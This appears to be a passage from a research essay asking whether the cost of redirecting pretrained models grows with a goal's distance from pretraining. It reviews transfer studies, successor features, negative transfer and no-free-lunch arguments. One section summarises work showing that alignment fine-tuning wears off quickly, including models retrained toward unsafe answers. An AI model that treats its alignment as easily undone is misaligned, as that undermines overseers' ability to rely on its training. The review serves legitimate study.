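But all nine generators imitate the same collection of text, so even the most distant pair is close by ordinary standards. The from-scratch baseline covers only the real stories, where the gap was 0.36 for two layers and 0.29 for four.

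### Style distance and training steps

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, design a marketplace for fine-tuned language models, where a buyer needs less training by starting from a model whose writing style is close to their own. To support their pricing, they regressed the number of training steps needed on the difference in style.

They used a separate network to turn a body of text into a vector of length 1 that represents its style. For each of three language models, they prepared 12 starting points by fine-tuning the model on texts in other styles. They then trained an adapter from each starting point towards one fixed target style, and counted the steps until the loss on held-out text changed by less than 0.1% over 50 steps. Three runs from each starting point gave 36 observations per model, to which they fitted a line:

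steps = β₀ + β₁ · d²

Here d is the straight-line distance between the two style vectors.

| Model | Parameters | β₀ | β₁ | Variance explained | Steps at d² = 1 ÷ steps at d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 45 | 842 | 94% | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion | 51 | 973 | 93% | 20.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 62 | 1,105 | 91% | 18.8 |

The number of steps beyond the fixed minimum rises in proportion to the square of the distance, so doubling d roughly quadruples it. For vectors of length 1, d² is twice the cosine distance, so plotting the steps against cosine distance gives a straight line. Points at middle distances tend to lie slightly below that line, which means that the true curve bends upwards a little even in d². Shen and colleagues consider the bend too small to affect their market.

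Each model has 36 observations, but these come from only 12 starting points and a single target. Keeping the target fixed removes its difficulty as a confound, but another target might give a different slope. The stopping rule detects when the loss stops improving, and a model trained from a distant starting point may plateau at a worse loss. In that case, the step counts would understate the steps needed to reach a given performance. The fixed minimum of 45 to 62 steps may come largely from the stopping rule, which needs 50 steps to detect a plateau.

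The regression also measures the distance between two fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, not the distance from the pretraining data. The original model could presumably already produce all the styles, so the result supports a gradual rise in the cost of redirecting a model from one familiar style to another.

In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues set a target loss in advance and counted the steps needed to reach it, which is a better measure of adaptation cost. They tested eight fine-tuned starting points for each of two language models on three target tasks, such as writing business emails. The starting point that turned out best needed 351 steps on average, compared with 400 for the one chosen from the sellers' own descriptions of their styles. That is 12% fewer steps, but both starting points were reasonable choices, so the result gives little evidence about distant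 ones.

### Excess risk at known distances

*LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial problem to test many distances from pretraining and includes a from-scratch baseline. A firm must decide how much of each product to stock after seeing one noisy observation of its demand. A small transformer estimates the typical demand for each product, and the firm orders accordingly. The excess risk is the expected extra cost of these orders compared with those of someone who knows how typical demand varies across products.

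In the target, typical demand follows a mixture of three bell curves centred on 1, 3 and 4. Zhang and colleagues pretrained 15 models on synthetic products from similar mixtures, with centres drawn at random between 0 and 5. They measured each model's distance from the target as the straight-line distance between the two lists of centres, then fine-tuned each model on 500 target observations, adjusting about 6,000 of its 50,000 parameters.

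Before fine-tuning, excess risk rose with distance. After fine-tuning, it was low for all 15 models and almost independent of distance. The model trained from scratch did much worse than any of the fine-tuned models. At distances below 2, the pretrained models did about as well without fine-tuning as with it, and sometimes better.

The team's theory gives a reason for the flat curve. Its main bound is

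estimation error ≤ min(fine-tuning error, domain gap) + approximation error

The domain gap grows with the difference between pretraining and target, the fine-tuning error shrinks as target data are added, and the approximation error depends on network size. As the difference increases, the bound rises with the domain gap until the gap reaches the fine-tuning error, then stays flat. More target data lowers the level at which the bound flattens.

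For four of the distances (1.41, 3.60, 4.12 and 4.58), the team also varied the target data from 10 to 700 observations, and the excess risk of the fine-tuned models fell at all four as the data increased. This comes close to measuring adaptation cost, since one could choose a level of risk and compare how much data is needed to reach it at each distance.

However, the distance is unreliable because it depends on the order in which the centres are listed. Mixtures centred on 4, 3 and 1 and on 1, 3 and 4 are identical, but the distance between the two lists is 4.24, more than three of the four distances above. Zhang and colleagues use the measure because it gives an upper limit on the true difference between mixtures, but that limit can be far too high. Some of the apparently distant models may therefore have been pretrained on nearly the right data, which would help to flatten the curve.

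The team also tried a target in which small random neural networks generate the typical demands, and the fine-tuned model improved quickly with little data. This target was far from the pretraining data but easy to learn, although the team presents it as highly complex. The networks only output values between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 for every product would already estimate typical demand with a mean squared error of at most 0.25, while the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1. The quick improvement therefore doesn't show that adapting to distant targets generally takes little data.

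### Choosing pretraining data for the target

One can also keep the target task fixed and choose pretraining data closer to it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this for standard benchmarks, such as multiple-choice science questions. The method ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by how well they match each benchmark training example, and scores each document by its highest rank. A simple classifier trained on these scores then predicts scores for the whole collection, and the model is pretrained on only the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

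The researchers trained over 500 models, using between 10¹⁹ and 10²² arithmetic operations for each. To reach the same average accuracy, models trained on the matched data needed about half the compute of models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong general-purpose selection, and slightly over a fifth of the compute of models trained on unfiltered text. Matching improved scores on 9 of the 10 benchmarks but reduced the models' broader ability.

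Selecting documents that resembled 39 other benchmarks also worked about as well as or better than the general-purpose selections. Part of the benefit therefore comes from choosing text useful for many tasks, and the rest comes from closeness to the target.

Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their best-matching example, so the matched data were still some way from the targets. The compute in this study is pretraining compute, and the models were not fine-tuned. Within these limits, moving the data closer reduced compute by a factor of two to five, which is substantial but far less than the steep pattern would produce over several units of distance.

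### The shapes side by side

| Study | Distances compared | Target's difficulty controlled | From-scratch baseline | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues | 2 | Partly, through baselines | Yes | Rising, shape unknown |
| Das and colleagues | 9 sources for each of 9 targets | Yes, by crossing | Real text only | Flat towards simpler text, gradual towards richer |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 per model | Yes, one target | No | Gradual, bending slightly upwards |
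| Zhang and colleagues | 15 | Yes, one target | Yes | Rising before fine-tuning, flat after |

None of these experiments showed a threshold or a cost that multiplies with each step. That is only weak evidence against either, because the targets in each experiment resemble one another. The most distant pair in Das and colleagues' study is two imitations of the same text, and the most distant pair in Zhang and colleagues' differs only in the positions of three bell curves. A threshold could lie well beyond the tested range.

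The transfer gap may grow with distance from the pretraining data, since Barnett found a much larger gap for an encyclopedia of a fictional world he invented than for recent mathematics papers. But such an encyclopedia is full of arbitrary facts, so this comparison also doesn't separate distance from difficulty.

### Whether larger models flatten the curve

A larger model could reduce the adaptation cost of distant targets in two ways. The cost could rise more slowly with distance, or the model's developers could pretrain it on more varied data, so that fewer targets are distant.

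There is little evidence that the curve is flatter for larger models. The ratio in the last column of Shen and colleagues' regression is between 19 and 20 for all three models, although the largest has four times as many parameters as the smallest. The three models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison is rough. In Das and colleagues' formula, the effect of the target's range was nearly the same for two layers as for four. Hernandez and colleagues found larger gains for larger models, but only on a single target, so their results can't show whether the gain is greater for distant targets.

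Larger models seem to do better with broader data. In the study of matched pretraining data, small models trained with 10²⁰ operations did best on about the top 3% of the text. The best share rose to about 30% at 10²³ operations, which is beyond the largest models the researchers trained. The trend appeared even when models did not have to repeat any text, so a shortage of data doesn't explain it. A large model can apparently benefit from text that is less relevant to the benchmarks, which should let it adapt to more targets.

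Das and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Isik and colleagues, who found that adding pretraining data steadily improved the fine-tuned model only when the pretraining and target data were well aligned.

### From small open models to frontier systems

The models in these experiments range from 50,000 parameters to a few billion. Their largest pretraining runs used 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of what the largest current systems use. Some of the results extend to frontier systems better than others.

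Target difficulty should also be a confound in frontier systems, because a hard subject takes more data to learn whatever the size of the model. A study that didn't correct for it would overstate the effect of distance. The asymmetry of transfer probably carries over too, since a source that contains the target's structure leaves less to learn at any scale.

The slopes are unlikely to carry over to frontier systems. These systems are trained on far more varied text than TinyStories, and usually post-trained, which greatly reduced the bits needed for adaptation in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' tests. A frontier system may need only a short prompt to handle a style or subject that is distant for a 1-billion-parameter model, in which case its curve would look flat over any range that a small model could also cover.

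For targets that are rare even in a frontier system's training data, the baseline is the obstacle, because nobody will train a frontier-sized network from random weights on each of 20 unusual targets just to find out how hard they are. Generated targets, like those Das and colleagues used, would take less compute because their lowest possible loss is known without a baseline. Researchers could build targets of equal entropy and range at increasing distances from ordinary text, then record how many tokens pretrained models of several sizes need to come within, say, 5% of that loss.

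## New goals in a familiar environment: evidence from reinforcement learning and language models

Most experiments on distance from pretraining change the goal and the environment together. When Das and colleagues moved a model from simple generated text to richer text, the model got a new target and also had to learn patterns that the simple text didn't contain. If adaptation is harder in such a study, the new patterns may account for all of the added difficulty. Measuring the difficulty of a new goal by itself requires keeping the environment fixed and changing only what counts as success.

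Distance in skill is how much a model must learn to do that it can't do yet, and distance in goal is how much the ranking of outcomes changes. Reversing the readmission sorter changes the goal a lot but requires almost no new skill. Teaching it to predict length of stay from the same notes changes the ranking less but requires some new skill.

A new goal can require new skills even when the environment stays the same. A chess program that has to lose on purpose can still work out what each move leads to. But if its opponent is also trying to lose, the program needs a strategy that its training never rewarded.

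### Reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps later multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, given the current state and action.

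The cleanest way to redirect a model is to change only its goal. Reinforcement learning allows this because the reward is separate from the dynamics. A researcher can give the same robot in the same room a new reward and change nothing else.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

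r = φ · w

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes what just happened, and w is a list of weights that expresses the goal. One of their examples is a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods vary. The quantities produced are the features φ and the prices are the weights w, so changing the prices changes the goal.

The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy π. With rewards of this form, the value is also a weighted sum:

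Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of each feature after taking action a in state s and then following π. They depend on the dynamics and the policy but not on the goal. To evaluate an old policy on a new goal, the agent only has to multiply the stored successor features by the new weights.

An agent with several old policies can then combine them by generalized policy improvement. In each state, it calculates the value of every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as each of the old ones, if the stored values are exact. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best policy for the new goal:

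loss in value ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

The weights of the new goal are w, and w_j are the weights of the j-th goal for which the agent has an optimal policy. The minimum picks the nearest known goal. φ_max is the greatest length the feature list can have, and ε is the largest error in the stored values.

If the weights of two goals are a distance δ apart, their rewards differ by at most φ_max · δ at any step, and their returns by at most φ_max · δ / (1 − γ). The bound is twice this difference in returns, because the old policy may earn up to that much less under the new reward than under the old one, and the best new policy may earn up to that much more.

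### A grid with two known goals

Suppose an agent stands in the centre of a 5 by 5 grid and can move one square or stay put at each step. A red square lies two steps to the west, a blue one two steps to the east and a green one two steps to the north. Three features record whether the agent ended the step on red, blue or green. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The agent has learned two policies, one for the weights (1, 0, 0) and one for (0, 1, 0). The first takes the agent to the red square and keeps it there, and the second does the same with the blue square. The walk to red earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so its value is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. From the starting position, the successor features of the first policy are (9, 0, 0) and those of the second are (0, 9, 0).

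Now we give the agent new goals without any further training. If several actions have the same value, it stays put when it can.

| New goal | Weights | Distance to nearest known goal | Largest loss under the bound | Best possible value | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, and a little green | (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Avoid red | (−1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 28.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Green only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 28.3 | 9 | 0 |

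For the first goal, the red policy is worth 9 and the blue policy 0, so the agent makes the best choice and goes to red. Avoiding red is also easy, since the blue policy never touches red. Reaching green differs from the known goals as much as avoiding red does, but neither policy ever visits the green square. Every first move therefore has a value of 0, and the agent has no route to green and gets nothing. If it had started next to green, it would have stepped onto it, because the reward would have been one move away.

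The goals of avoiding red and reaching green are therefore equally distant as measured by weights, but the skills they require are not. The distance in weights limits how large the loss can be but does not determine its size.

The bound is linear, so the loss before any new training is at most proportional to the distance. A different scale for distance could not turn this into a steep curve, because distance and loss are both measured in units of reward. But the bound is loose. It exceeds the best possible value of 9 once the distance passes 0.45, and if γ were 0.99, the factor in front would be 200 instead of 20. We also can't use it to work out how many more training steps the agent would need to find the green square.

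### Rewards that the features can't express

Suppose the new goal gives a reward of 1 for standing on an uncoloured square two steps to the south. No set of weights on the three colours can express this reward, so it lies outside the span of the features. The best fit gives every colour a weight of 0, which leaves the agent with no goal.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the bound to such rewards:

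loss in value ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) · (‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε)

Here r is the new reward, r_i is any reward that the features can express, r_j are the rewards of the known goals, and ‖·‖ is now the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term is the distance from the new reward to the span. The team concludes that performance should degrade gradually as a goal moves away from the span.

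In the grid, we can choose the red reward as r_i. It differs from the new reward by at most 1 and is a known goal, so the bound on the agent's loss is 20. The best value is 9 and the agent gets 0, so performance does not decline gracefully here. Reweighting the features doesn't help, because they don't distinguish the square from the rest of the floor. The agent has to learn a new feature as well as a new route.

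The 2018 paper also shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as the features. The three colours in the grid already do this, since each is the reward for one simple goal. The goals an agent can be redirected to without further training then depend on the goals it was trained on.

### Tests with many rewards

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues first tested their method, successor features, in a simulated space of four rooms containing three classes of object. The agent had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal region. Every 20,000 steps, the reward for each class changed to a new random value between −1 and 1. Over 250 such tasks, successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies in a different way. That method did about twice as well as learning without transfer.

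The reward in these rooms depends on four features, so redirecting the agent means estimating four numbers. An agent that learned the features from the first 20 tasks seemed to reach good performance even faster than one given the exact features. The team suggests that the learned features were active over more of the space, which gave a denser learning signal.

In the second test, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach one of 12 targets. It trained on only four, but its performance on the other eight also improved during training. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already included the untrained goals in the features' span. The result shows that transfer works inside that span, but not how an agent copes with a goal its designers did not expect.

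### Pretraining without a reward

An agent can also pretrain with no external reward and receive one afterwards. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for this, *URLB*, in which agents explore without reward and then adapt to twelve control tasks in three simulated domains. None of the eight methods they implemented solved it. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) later reported near-optimal performance using images alone.

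The 2022 paper lists one limitation: the environment hardly changes between the two phases, which makes it easier for an agent to learn how the environment works. This is an advantage for a test of redirection. The result suggests that an agent that understands its environment can adapt to the usual goals of a control benchmark with little further training, though people chose those goals because they thought them worth testing.

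Later systems try to skip the adaptation phase. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behaviour foundation model as one that gives near-optimal policies for any reward in a given environment, with little or no extra computation. Many of these models use forward-backward representations, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains as follows. The value of an action is a sum over future states, in which each state's reward counts in proportion to how often the agent will visit that state, with later visits discounted. The model approximates these visit rates, relative to how common each state is in the training data, by a product of two learned lists of numbers:

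visits to s⁺ after taking a in s ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺)

F is the forward representation, B is the backward one, and z is a list of numbers that stands for a task. Multiplying the visits by the reward and averaging over the training states gives

value = F(s, a, z) · z, where z = average of r(s) · B(s)

To redirect the model, one therefore calculates a new z from a sample of states with their rewards, leaving the network unchanged. In a related version, z comes from a linear regression of the reward on learned features. With 50 features, 50 well-chosen states with exact rewards would be enough to determine z. Storing z at 16 bits per number would take 800 bits, far less than the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed for language models.

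Redirecting the model takes little extra work because pretraining has already covered a large family of goals. The model draws many random values of z and learns a policy for each before anyone chooses a goal. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls the method only pseudo reward-free.

Such a model can be judged by its shortfall, which is how much less its policy for a given reward earns than an agent trained on that reward alone. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that if the reward lies in the span of the learned features, the regression recovers it exactly and the resulting policy is optimal. This assumes that pretraining has fully succeeded. For any other reward, the regression finds the closest one the features can express, and the shortfall depends on what the features leave out.

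The phrase "any reward" therefore needs qualifying. In the 5 by 5 grid, a reward can assign a different number to each of the 25 squares, so the space of possible rewards has 25 dimensions, and three features cover only three of them. Which rewards they cover depends on how the model learns its features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features learned by predicting the next state can collapse, leading to poor results on some tasks.

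Designers may also favour some goals on purpose. *BFM-Zero* (2025) presents a model for controlling a humanoid robot, which users can prompt with a reward or a motion to copy. Training also encourages the policies to resemble recorded human movement. That should help with walking or waving, but presumably makes the model worse at goals that require movements no person makes.

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests redirection differently, by fine-tuning across eight humanoid tasks with the same state and action spaces. An agent trains on one task for a million steps, then keeps its weights and trains on another for 500,000. Of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks, 54 change the reward. The other two, between the stair and slide tasks, change only the layout of the environment. Some of the 54 presumably change the layout too, so even this design doesn't fully isolate the effect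 of a new goal.

### Negative transfer between robot tasks

Redirecting an agent by fine-tuning can also fail badly. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks in a row: sweep-into, push-wall and window-close. An agent trained from scratch on push-wall or window-close reaches a success rate of about 0.8 or more after 3 million steps. But after learning sweep-into, the agent completely failed to learn push-wall in the same number of steps, although all its weights were free to change. This happened with both learning algorithms they used, SAC and PPO.

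Loss of plasticity doesn't explain this well. The agent learned the third task, window-close, much better than the second, whereas a network that had lost plasticity should have struggled with both. Four methods designed to restore plasticity also left the success rate on push-wall far below that of an agent trained from scratch. The failure seems to depend on which task came first.

The team then chose 24 tasks that an agent can learn from scratch, sorted them into eight groups by name, and ran 780 experiments with two tasks each. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, push tasks did little harm to later tasks but were often hard to learn after others. Sweep tasks harmed later tasks and were also hard to learn after others, while plate tasks rarely had either problem. As with the vision tasks, the effect depends on which task is learned first.

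The next table gives the average transfer for longer task sequences. Transfer is the success rate on each task after training on the earlier ones, minus the success rate when training from scratch, so a negative number means negative transfer.

| Sequence of tasks | Fine-tuning, SAC | Fine-tuning, PPO | Reset & Distill, SAC | Reset & Distill, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.096 | −0.379 | −0.002 | 0.025 |
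| Random | −0.193 | −0.425 | −0.014 | 0.013 |
| Hard | −0.500 | −0.624 | −0.041 | 0.025 |

The team chose the easy and hard sequences for their very low and very high negative transfer, so the random sequence is the best guide to how common the problem is. Even on that sequence, PPO's success rate dropped by over 40 percentage points on average.

Reset & Distill gives the agent new random weights before each task and trains a second network to imitate what it learns. This removes the harm by giving up transfer, so its transfer scores should be close to zero. A variant that reset the weights but fed the new network features from the old one again struggled with push-wall. The published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), adds that recent methods for increasing positive transfer didn't solve the problem either.

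These experiments don't isolate the effect of how much the goals differ. The robot stays the same, but the objects in front of it change, and the paper allows each task its own states and dynamics as well as its own reward. The experiments do show that a pretrained network can fail to learn a task in an amount of training that is ample for a new network.

Part of the reason may be that a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data. Its old policy determines which states it visits first, and it learns little about the others. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes one way this goes wrong. An agent may start out competent in both the early and late parts of a task, but small errors at the beginning of fine-tuning keep it from reaching the late part. Its policy there deteriorates for lack of practice, and recovering the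 lost skill takes long training. The need for long training therefore doesn't always mean that the target task was distant, since the agent may have started with the skill it needed.

### Elasticity in language models

Nobody can write down the reward weights that pretraining produced in a language model, but one can test whether training the model back towards its pretrained behaviour takes less training than moving it away. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency to return elasticity. It defines a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the fine-tuning did, brings it back to within a small distance of its original behaviour.

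One theory treats a language model as a compressor of text. The model is trained on a large dataset (pretraining), then a small one (alignment, which trains the model to behave as people want), then a very small third one (a later disturbance). As the third dataset grows, the model gets worse at compressing both the pretraining and the alignment data, but its compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of their sizes. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 30 million of alignment, the alignment would wear off about 100,000 times as fast as the pretraining.

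The theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets jointly, whereas real fine-tuning comes after pretraining. It also assumes a particular statistical form for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The predicted ratio depends on the amount of data and not on its content, so an ordinary goal and a bizarre one would wear off at about the same rate if they came with equal amounts of data.

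In the first experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a version after each third of the data. They collected answers from each version, then trained the later versions on the answers of earlier ones and the earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The table shows the training loss for Llama2-7B when the first and third versions were trained on each other's answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Back, from third to first | Forward, from first to third |
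|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.2011 | 0.2542 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |

Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons the team reports, across three models and three datasets. The difference ranged from about 0.1% to 30%. On the safety data, it was below 6% in seven of the nine cases.

The consistency is impressive, but the two directions have different targets. The first version's answers may simply be easier to predict than the third's, whatever the starting model. This is the same confound between difficulty and distance, and training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help rule it out. The experiment also compares losses after training rather than the number of examples needed to reach a given loss. All three versions had already been fine-tuned, so no run starts from the pretrained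 model or returns fully to it.

The second experiment is closer to a pure redirection. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The more positive data a model had seen, the faster its score fell once the negative training began, and the lower it levelled off. They attribute the fast drop to the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to the model having come close to that behaviour.

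Part of this has a simpler explanation. A model that starts with a higher share of positive reviews has further to fall, since the share can't drop below zero. This doesn't explain why models with more positive training ended up lower than the others, so some real effect probably remains. But reversing sentiment in either direction takes only a small change in skill. We would also expect a quick switch from positive to negative if reversals generally took little training and pretraining didn't bias the model toward its earlier behavior.

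The effect was stronger in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of one model pretrained on more text. If that holds at larger scales, more pretraining might make a new goal less stable without making it harder to reach. Elasticity mainly concerns how well a model keeps a new goal under later training, which is separate from how hard the goal is to reach.

### Ordinary and odd goals

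None of these experiments trains one model to pursue a series of goals, from ordinary to strange, and counts how many examples each goal requires. Barreto and colleagues drew their rewards at random, Ahn and colleagues used standard robot tasks, and Ji and colleagues reversed a single preference. In the closest evidence for language models, which concerns beliefs rather than goals, implanted claims took hold less firmly when they contradicted basic facts.

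A model could read the opening of a film review and choose one of eight endings. The goal might be to choose the most positive ending, the most negative, the one with the most spelling mistakes or the one with the fewest letters "e". Each goal selects one ending in eight, so the targets are equally small. Because a language model sees tokens and may be bad at counting letters, researchers would first ask it directly to pick out each kind of ending, before any fine-tuning. Goals on which it did equally well would be roughly matched in skill. Researchers could then fine-tune the same saved weights towards each goal, without stating the goal in the prompt, and record how many examples it took to reach 90% accuracy. Among goals matched in skill, differences in that number would measure distance in goal.

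## From rising cost to target-neutrality: the argument premise by premise

Suppose the experiment with eight endings showed that odd goals take far more examples than ordinary ones. Someone could then argue that the model has no target-neutral capacity:

1. If a system's capacity were target-neutral, redirecting it would cost the same whatever the target.
2. The cost of redirecting a pretrained model rises steeply with the target's distance from the pretraining data.
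3. The rise reflects the model's capacity, and not something else that varies with the target.
4. So the model's capacity is not target-neutral.

If the three premises are true, so is the conclusion. But the conclusion could still be true if one of them is false, so objecting to a premise is not enough to defend target-neutral capacity.

### Every target has to be specified

Suppose a printer can print any string of 10 million bits equally easily. We can get a string of all ones by sending an instruction of perhaps a hundred bits. To get one particular record of 10 million coin flips, we almost certainly have to send the whole record. Yet the two targets are equally small, since exactly one string meets each. The length of the instruction needed to redirect a system can therefore depend on the target even when the system's capacity doesn't.

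A target's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Most targets have a long description length because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ᵐ − 1 programs shorter than m bits, and each program produces at most one string. Of the 1,024 ways to label ten discharge notes, at most 127 have a description shorter than 7 bits. With 1,000 notes, fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description shorter than 900 bits.

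Most goals people care about are among the small minority that have short descriptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that virtually all data drawn uniformly at random is hard to compress, while real datasets compress well. It also finds that neural networks are biased toward simple explanations, which suits them to such datasets.

Specifying a goal by example can take many examples even when the goal has a short description. Each example that picks one ending out of eight conveys at most 3 bits, so singling out one goal among 2³⁰⁰ takes at least 100 examples, however good the learner is. The same goal might need no examples if it were stated in a sentence.

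A short description doesn't make a goal easy to achieve, either. Yudkowsky's example is making a cryptographic hash (a scrambled summary) of the state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. The goal fits in one sentence, but nobody knows how to pursue it. A neutral system would still need resources to overcome a target's difficulty as well as to specify the target.

The first premise is therefore false as stated, but we can repair it. If a system's capacity were target-neutral, redirecting it would require no more than specifying the target and overcoming the target's own difficulty. Rising cost counts against neutrality only if it remains when we compare goals that have descriptions of equal length and are equally hard for a new network to learn.

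### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to prove the conclusion without any evidence about adaptation. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 version covers search algorithms, which look for a good candidate by trying candidates one at a time and seeing their scores. All such algorithms do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a searcher may open two of them to look for a 1. The searcher fails only if both opened boxes contain 0, and the third box can then contain either number. Every searcher therefore fails on two of the eight possible fillings and succeeds on six, even if it chooses its second box after seeing what the first contains.

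Now suppose someone always sorts the boxes so that 0s come before 1s, which leaves four fillings: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A searcher that starts with the right-hand box succeeds on three of the four, while one that opens the left and middle boxes succeeds on two. The first searcher's advantage comes from the restriction to sorted boxes. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes more generally that an algorithm that does especially well on one set of functions must do correspondingly badly on the others. So no system can beat random search by the same margin on every target.

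This proof covers all conceivable targets, which is more than most people mean by a general capacity. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to the assumption that every possible assignment is equally likely, because the data a learner has seen would then provide no evidence about anything it hasn't seen. Under that assumption, no amount of pretraining could help with any target.

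According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem holds for a finite set of functions exactly when the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed if rearranging the scores of any function in it gives another function in the set. The set of sorted boxes is not closed, since rearranging 001 can give 100, which is not sorted. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of fillings for three boxes are closed, and only 31 of 65,535 for four boxes. They report that closed sets are a negligible share in general and that problem classes relevant in practice are unlikely to be among them.

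*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* replies that someone who assumes a distribution favouring their own algorithm has no formal justification for expecting it to do well, unless they can argue for that distribution. A newer version of the theorem also averages over all distributions instead of all functions. The reply is correct, but the case for a structured world rests on evidence, such as the fact that real datasets compress, and not on a formal argument.

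The theorem also has little bearing on redirection, because it concerns ignorance of the world. If we change the goal from finding a 1 to finding a 0, a searcher that knows about the sorting can start with the left-hand box instead and again succeed on three fillings out of four, so the same knowledge is equally useful for both goals.

### Universal intelligence and the reference machine

One can also average over all targets while giving the simpler ones more weight. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define the intelligence of an agent π as

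Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the description length of μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, scaled from 0 to 1. An environment includes its rewards, so the sum covers every goal that a program can express. This makes Υ the most natural candidate for a measure of target-neutral capacity.

K depends on a reference machine, in effect the programming language in which we count the bits. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. But because K is in the exponent, a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of two agents can change with the machine.

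*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. Its example is AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent that gets the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever if an agent's first action matches AIXI's, and 1 forever otherwise. We can choose a new reference machine on which this environment has a program so short that its weight is 0.99. On that machine, the original AIXI agent scores at most 0.01, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. The paper also proves the converse, that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

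These machines are contrived, but requiring that an acceptable machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with a short translator would exclude fewer of them than one would hope. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the machine makes AIXI follow a policy we choose as long as AIXI expects more than a small reward ε from it. With ε at 1%, that machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to include the chosen policy. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary.

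Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness tested a version of this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They sampled environments from a simple machine and got qualitatively the same results after making several small changes to the machine. They describe this as a single data point.

Even on a natural machine, Υ is not neutral between targets. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has 1/2⁹⁰ the weight of one that takes 10.

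A pretrained model is like a reference machine, because its weights determine which goals are short to specify. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show this directly, since a few thousand bits were enough to specify a task the model had already learned. Two goals that are equally short in English may therefore take very different numbers of bits to specify to the model. A critic of target-neutral capacity can say that this difference is what it means for a model to suit some goals better than others.

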